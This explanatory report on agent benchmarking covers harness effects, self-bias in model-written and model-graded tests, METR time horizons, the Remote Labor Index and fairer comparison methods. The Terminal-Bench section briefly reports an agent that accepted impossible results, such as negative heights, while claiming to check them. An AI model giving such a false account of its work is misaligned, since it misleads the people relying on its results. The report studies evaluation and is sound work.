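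In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), no harness was best for all ten models. On 274 office and software tasks, nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, had a gap of 39.2 points, scoring 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Models with higher scores tended to vary less between harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be luck, but the 39-point gap is too large for that. *ANCHOR* (2026) found a similar outlier among coding agents. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 27.7 points lower in Cline than in OpenCode, while two other models scored 10.5 and 14.1 points higher in Cline.

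A large pairing effect can have an ordinary technical cause. In Liu and Han's experiments, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When the model's reply exceeded the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that point, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, although chance could still explain the increase. Yet OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

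The small average effects therefore don't assure a company that another developer's test of its assistant is fair. A comparison tests one rival in one harness, and that harness may lower the rival's score by much more than the average. This can happen unintentionally. The testers may not know that the rival's replies are hitting a length limit, because their own assistant never writes replies that long.

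### Do models do better in their own maker's harness?

A suite built from a system's own tools sometimes favours that system, but not as a rule. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *ClawsBench* (2026), which tested four models on office tasks in their makers' harnesses and in OpenClaw. The models scored 2 to 29 points higher in their makers' harnesses, with the largest gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex. When both harnesses had written guidance on the tasks, the lead shrank to between 1 and 6 points. Much of the advantage seems to have come from background information that the makers' harnesses already supplied. Yao and colleagues also cite AgencyBench, which found that companies' own models did best in their own harnesses.

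Yao and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models are mixed. On the 274 general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex, 71.6 in Claude Code and 73.1 in OpenClaw, and only one of the seven harnesses did worse than Codex. On 26 tasks that involve images or other material besides text, Sol scored highest in Codex, but by only 0.4 points.

Liu and Han looked for an advantage from using a developer's own harness where they thought it most likely, with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. On the 45 hard tasks, the model passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead, though the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from zero to four points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also showed no visible advantage in DeepSeek's own harness, where it passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with between 19 and 23 in the other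 harnesses.

Other comparisons point the same way:

- In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did best in Claude Code, Claude Opus in the independent harness Hermes, and GLM-5.3 in Codex.
- In *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules, GPT-5.2 scored well above its Codex result in a third-party harness.
- In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve a harness, makers' harnesses won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent.
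- In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models built harnesses for a weaker model. Working on their own maker's platform improved the result by an average of 0.013, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

A strong model in a well-connected outside harness probably loses a few points at most. The big losses come from missing information, tools the model can't call and limits it keeps hitting. Testers can look for all three in the transcripts.

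### Tests that a model writes or grades itself

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so the company may be tempted to have the assistant's model write fifty more goal chains and the correct result for each. Two studies measured how models perform on tests they wrote themselves. Both used questions or translations rather than agent tasks, so their figures are only a rough guide for goal chains.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and then had all seven take every test. Because some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They did the same for tests by people, and defined self-bias as

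self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scored 60 per cent on a mathematics test, a self-bias of 0.103 would add about six percentage points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

Yuan and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. For example, they isolated the effect of errors in the answer key by keeping the human-written questions and letting the model supply the answers.

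| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contains the model's own mistakes | 67% | 80% |
| The questions cover what the model is good at | 18% | 11% |
| The wording suits the model | 15% | 9% |

The largest cause would carry over easily to agents. Suppose the assistant's model always takes a meeting "next Friday" to mean the coming Friday, and uses that date in the expected result for a goal chain. The assistant then makes the same mistake when it attempts the chain, and passes. A rival fails if it asks the user which Friday she means or finds the right one from the inbox.

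Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated writing a test from grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language pair, and all three translated them. In one condition, an independent program graded the translations; in the other, the model that had written the texts did. The table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, averaged over translations from four languages into English.

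| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote and graded the test | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When the three models each wrote and graded a test, each one ranked itself first. Claude's translations had an average rank of 1.12 on Claude's own test, but 1.56 and 1.78 on the other two models' tests. Writing the test alone created some bias, and grading it as well increased the bias for all three.

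Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to repetition. Although the models were told to vary their topics and style, each one's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. The effect was strongest in languages that the models wrote poorly, such as Aymara and Bemba. The study focused on such languages because the models translated between major languages almost perfectly, which left little room for a bias to show. The ranks that other models assign also only approximate the true ranks, since those models have biases too.

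A similar doubt arises when the grader comes from the same model family as one of the agents tested, even if people wrote the tasks. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang and colleagues used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to grade every agent, and that same combination came first with 57.38, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 5 at 57.31. The files did not name the models, but a model may recognise its own style. The 0.07-point lead is far too small to be evidence of favouritism or of a real difference between the agents. Grading the work again with another company's model would show whether the ranking depends on the grader.

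### Working out a home advantage

Two companies can estimate the home advantage if each runs both systems on its own suite. Suppose system A and system B get these made-up scores, in per cent:

| | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's suite | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| On B's suite | 65 | 85 | −20 |

Assume that each system gains the same number of points, relative to the other, when the suite is its own. Then

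true lead + home advantage = 30

true lead − home advantage = −20

Adding the two equations gives a true lead of 5 points for A, and subtracting them gives a home advantage of 25 points. A would appear 30 points better than B on A's suite alone, and 20 points worse on B's. These results hold even if one suite is harder than the other, provided the extra difficulty lowers both systems' scores by the same amount.

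The result depends heavily on the assumption that each system gains equally from being tested on its own suite. If A gained 40 points this way and B only 10, the observed scores would not change, but B would be the better system by 10 points. If A gained 10 and B gained 40, A would be better by 20. Scores from the two suites cannot distinguish these cases. Adding a third suite, built by someone with no stake in either system, could do so as long as its tasks cover the same kinds of work.

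Both estimates are also subject to chance. With 100 tasks in each suite, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 17 to 33 points for the home advantage and from about −3 to 13 points for A's true lead. The companies could therefore be confident that home advantage existed without knowing which system was better.

The 25 points may also include differences that users care about. If A's suite consists of calendar tasks and B's of email tasks, A may be better at calendars and B at email. The companies could find out how much comes from poor connections by improving the adapters and rerunning the suites. If B's score on A's suite then rose from 60 to 75, half of A's 30-point lead on that suite would have come from the way A's developers had connected B, which is of no benefit to customers.

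### When an in-house suite is the right test

A home advantage largely cancels out when a company compares its system with an earlier version. If the office assistant passes nine tool tasks before an update and five after it, both scores include the same advantage, so the drop is a reason to look for a fault. Software developers routinely do this kind of comparison, called regression testing, to check that a change has not broken anything.

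On Liu and Han's hard tasks, 13 per cent of results changed between two runs of the same agent. If the assistant's 16 tasks were equally unstable, about two results would change even without an update, so the developers should run both versions several times before relying on a small difference. The assistant's advantage on the suite also stops cancelling out between versions if the developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes, because each new version then fits the tasks better than the last.

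An in-house suite can also test the tools rather than the agent. *Is it agentic enough?* (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face, describes such a test of Transformers, the company's widely used software library for running AI models. To make the library easier for agents to use, Hugging Face wrote a command that does in one line what used to take a short program. It also wrote a Skill, a document that the harness loads into the model's context, to explain the command. It then gave several open models the same tasks with versions of the library from before and after the change.

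The largest models finished faster with the new command and its Skill, but some small ones did worse. Qwen3-14B got 67 per cent of tasks right with a plain installation and 43 per cent with the Skill. On the simplest task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, it scored 100 per cent with a copy of the library's source code and zero with the Skill. The transcripts showed that it did worse because it often didn't type the command into a command line as intended. In 39 of its 56 runs with the Skill, it either tried to call the command as if it were one of the harness's tools or concluded that it had no way of doing the task.

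The change also increased the amount of input, because agents that had a copy of the source code often read the new files before starting. Median input for the large models rose from about 4,000 to 6,400 tokens. For the small model Qwen3-4B, it rose from about 2,400 to 23,000, with no gain in accuracy.

No outside benchmark could have revealed these problems, because the command was new. Hugging Face would probably have released the command unchanged if it had tested only the largest models. The company had chosen tasks that suited its own library, but this didn't matter because it was comparing versions of that library, not claiming that the library was better than anyone else's.

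The office assistant's developers could do the same with their calendar. If three different models all enter the length of an appointment in the wrong field, the problem is probably the description of that field. The developers can use the suite this way without setting a pass mark or comparing their assistant with a rival system.

### Making the comparison fairer

A company that wants to compare its assistant with a rival should first consider where the tasks come from. Someone outside the company could write them from a description of office work, without seeing a list of the assistant's tools. Alternatively, the company could draw them at random from real users' requests, before anyone checks whether the assistant can handle them. If an assistant lacks a tool that a task needs, it fails the task, just as it would in real use.

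Testing both assistants on unfamiliar tools can show how much of one assistant's lead comes from knowing its own company's tools. The company could connect both assistants to a third firm's calendar and give them the same documentation. More simply, it could rename the functions in its own calendar and change the date format. If its assistant's score drops by 20 points and the rival's stays the same, its assistant was relying on details that the rival had no chance to learn. For the repair level, the company could randomly select bugs from software that neither firm wrote, before either assistant has tried them.

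Testers should publish the pass marks, budget and number of attempts before the first run. A limit on time or money is fairer than a limit on tool calls if the two assistants' tools divide the work differently.

The rival also needs a full adapter. Shi and colleagues check theirs with parity experiments, which run the same agent, with the same model and settings, on the original benchmark and the adapted version. If the average scores differ by more than the variation between repeated runs would explain, something is wrong with the adapter. The company could give the rival a few simple tasks in its own software and then repeat them through the adapter. It could also invite the rival's developers to inspect the connection and read the transcripts of failed runs, since they would quickly notice if their assistant's replies were being cut short.

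The company's choice of harness should depend on what it is claiming. Customers buy a whole assistant, so a comparison of products should leave each model in the harness it comes with. For a claim about the models alone, Zhang and colleagues recommend two designs in their paper on disclosing the harness. One is to run every model in the same harness and name it, although the ranking may not hold in another. The other is to run every model in several harnesses and report how often the ranking changes. With two models, three harnesses and two runs of the 16 tasks, the second design would take 192 attempts. Repeating each run shows whether a gap is larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

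If the company uses models to write or grade tasks, it should use several from different makers. Yuan and colleagues had their models rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers, and gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest. This brought the average self-bias close to zero and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. For the office assistant, it would be easier to have a person check every reference result, which would take an afternoon for five goal chains.

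A company that can't do all this can still publish its own assistant's scores, say that it built the suite around its own tools, and leave out the rival's scores.

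## How do three-level suites compare with established agent benchmarks?

The company could avoid most of the advantage of writing its own tests by running its assistant on other people's benchmarks. τ-bench tests agents on customer service, Terminal-Bench on command-line work and OSWorld on desktop tasks. METR's time horizon uses a continuous scale instead of levels, and the Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects.

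### Customer service, command lines and desktops

τ-bench comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and on some tasks also checks the reply for certain information. The successor τ²-bench adds phone support, where the customer can act too, so the agent may have to talk someone through switching off flight mode.

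τ-bench tasks are closest to the invented suite's goal chains, but τ-bench customers reveal details gradually and sometimes want things that the policy forbids, and the office assistant has not faced either difficulty.

Terminal-Bench launched with 80 command-line tasks, which its team and outside contributors wrote by hand. Each has its own environment, a human-checked solution and a set of software tests that grade the agent's work. The designers also wrote a simple harness, Terminus, to avoid favouring any one model. In an easy task, the agent has to learn an unfamiliar encryption program from its manual, which the company's tool tasks never require. In a harder one, it has to fit two peaks in a light spectrum from a file that doesn't use the usual unit. One agent looked for the peaks in the wrong place and accepted impossible results, such as negative heights, while saying it was checking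 them.

OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. The agent works from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the resulting files or settings. In 2024, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best agent completed 12 per cent. The agent's figure is long out of date, but the human one is still useful for comparison. An assistant that adds appointments perfectly through its own "add" function could still fail an OSWorld task because it can't find the right button.

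### METR's time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, and reports the length of task that an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

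1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and programs grade the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
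4. It reads off the times at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four. The curve is then equivalent to

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)ˢ

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses a made-up agent with a horizon of two hours and *s* = 1.

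| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The shorter figure is more relevant for an assistant that works unsupervised. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

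Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. It also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

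METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task.

#### The latest estimates

In the original paper, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged the suite and, in January 2026, released Time Horizon 1.1, in which the doubling time since 2019 was almost unchanged, going from 195.8 days to 196.5.

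On this version, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% interval 2.7 to 10.4), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

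By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In November it published new results from an update that added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, also described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original rate.

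#### How firm are the numbers?

METR's time horizon trend is less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times are all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3.

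The direction of any error is also unclear. METR's averages leave out people who failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, because its testers, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers, lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs.

Analysis choices affect results more when agents solve nearly all the tasks. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models.

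Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

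A small suite has an extreme form of the same problem with long tasks. Suppose people need one minute for each of the company's tool tasks, ten minutes for a goal chain and two hours for the bug. A plain logistic fit to the assistant's results (nine of ten, three of five and one of one) gives a 50% horizon of about ten hours. If the assistant had failed the bug task, the horizon would be 13 minutes. The estimate depends almost entirely on that one result, and ten hours is far longer than any task in the suite.

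#### Clean tasks and messy work

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, including computer use and self-driving. METR found similar exponential trends there, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

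Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons implied by METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from a general capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. Real requests can also be impossible, which would shorten the companies' horizons. But these effects would have to be large to account for a 33-fold difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also says that OpenAI reports its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

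METR's November update included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 paid freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours per project. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth about $144,000.

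An agent has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's version is at least as good.

The best agent's rate was 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months. Some of the rise may be due to the stronger harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used for the later tests.

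These projects are more realistic than the company's goal chains, but easier to specify than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on the index rise. But they say a high score would not imply that agents could automate a whole profession, because the projects are too self-contained. A freelancer's client decides what to commission and gathers the files before the work begins.

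The index would also be the wrong test for the office assistant, which has no tools for drawing buildings or animating videos. The assistant would score close to zero whether or not it can arrange a meeting.

### The suites side by side

| Suite | Tasks | Who wrote them | Grader | Human comparison | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented suite | 16 | The assistant's developers | Programs | None | The assistant works with its own tools |
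| τ-bench | 165 | A company that sells customer-service agents | Programs | No human score | The agent can serve simulated customers within written rules |
| Terminal-Bench (at launch) | 80 | The project's team and contributors | Software tests | A checked solution for each task, no human score | The agent can do technical jobs on a command line |
| OSWorld | 369 | Mostly academic researchers | Programs | 72% of tasks completed | The agent can operate ordinary desktop programs |
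| METR's time horizon (1.1) | 228 | METR and other task designers | Mostly programs | Human times, measured for most tasks | The agent can do self-contained software tasks up to about a certain length |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelancers supplied real projects | People | A professional's finished work | The agent's work matches what a client paid for |

The invented suite is the only one whose authors also developed the agent under test. The other benchmarks are not all fully independent, though, since Sierra has a commercial interest in what people expect of customer-service agents. Only the Remote Labor Index compares each result directly with a person's work on the same job.

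None of the five established measures has levels that an agent must pass in order. Terminal-Bench combines easy and hard tasks in a single score, and METR places them on one scale by how long they take people. The company's levels separate different kinds of work, but the company can't use them to say how difficult a task its assistant can handle.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Established benchmarks also have faults. For example, τ-bench can reward an agent for doing nothing, and OSWorld includes broken web tasks. Readers also often can't tell exactly what produced a published score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found two SWE-bench Verified results, nominally for the same model, that differed by about ten points, and they still couldn't decide which to cite after an afternoon of reading.

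In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older static ones, such as MMLU. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five kinds of information. The mean score was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the static ones. The last column of the table shows what the company could publish about its own suite.

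| Information | Agent mean | Static mean | For the invented suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 | The version of the suite and grader, and that all 16 tasks were run |
| Harness and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable | The prompt, tools and limits, and a digital fingerprint of the environment |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 | The model, the date and the number of attempts |
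| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 | Tokens, time and money |
| Causes of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 | A cause for each failed task |

Without the harness row, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's mean score for the agent benchmarks would fall slightly, to 0.36, contrary to their suggestion that the row lowers the agent benchmarks' scores. The largest gap is in cost, which none of the eight agent papers disclosed.

One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field. OSWorld's score of 0.30 is especially uncertain because the auditor had to rely on the paper's abstract and its software page. The scores also measure how much a paper discloses rather than how good the work is, so a careful experiment with a short write-up would score poorly.

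A benchmark's tools can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined the tools in four agent benchmarks. In AgentDojo, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behaved differently from their descriptions. The researchers also reported their findings to the developers of τ²-bench. They recommend that graders check the stored data, as the dentist task's grader already does, instead of trusting a tool's message that it succeeded.

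### Checking a new ladder against a benchmark

If the company's goal chains measure the ability to pursue a goal with tools, agents that do well on them should also do well on similar tests by other people. The company could run several agents on its chains and on τ-bench, keeping each agent's model and harness the same, and compare the rankings. Here are made-up results for five agents:

| Agent | Rank on goal chains | Rank on τ-bench | Squared difference |
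|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* agents without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The sum is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about 7 per cent of the time, because five agents can finish in 120 different orders and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more. If the company tried five unrelated benchmarks and reported only the best match, the chance of a correlation this high would rise to about 29 per cent.

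A rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the two tests might rank agents in somewhat opposite orders. With 20 agents and the same correlation, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.92. The company would also need more chains, because many of the 20 agents would tie with only five. Comparing the highest level each agent passed would produce even more ties, because only four results are possible.

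The choice of agents matters as much as their number. Mixing very weak and very strong agents inflates the agreement between benchmarks, even between a test of meetings and a test of mathematics, just as it inflates the coefficient of reproducibility. A more informative check would use agents of similar strength and add an unrelated benchmark. If the goal chains agree with τ-bench no better than with a mathematics test, they may be measuring general ability more than anything specific to office work. The repair level needs to be compared with a different benchmark, such as SWE-bench or FrontierCode.

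A new suite can correlate poorly with established benchmarks and still be good. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on business tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Traditional benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which built the suite. A disagreement between two tests doesn't show which one better predicts performance on real work. To settle that, testers need a third measure, such as how often users have to correct the agent.

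Even if two tests rank agents in the same order, that doesn't show whether any of the agents is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

### What a short ladder does better

METR's procedure takes at least one to two weeks per model and involves about 1,000 runs, with several people reviewing the suspicious ones. Roig's suite has 570 items and normally runs eight times, for 4,560 attempts per model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that running all of OSWorld or SWE-bench costs thousands of dollars per model. The invented suite has 16 tasks, and most take the assistant no more than a few minutes, so the company could run the suite several times overnight after every change to the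 prompt.

Even established evaluators sometimes use very few tasks. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR tested it on only five difficult tasks during ten working days of access. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model under a tight budget. METR used the tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and called the evaluation preliminary. A few hard tasks can be informative if testers study each run closely and keep their claims modest.

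Failures are also easier to trace in a three-level suite. Separate scores for each level help developers decide where to look first, unlike a fall in a time horizon or an automation rate, and the developers can read the transcripts of all five goal chains in a morning. They can also add a task as soon as a user reports a new kind of mistake, without waiting for the maintainers of a public benchmark to cover it.
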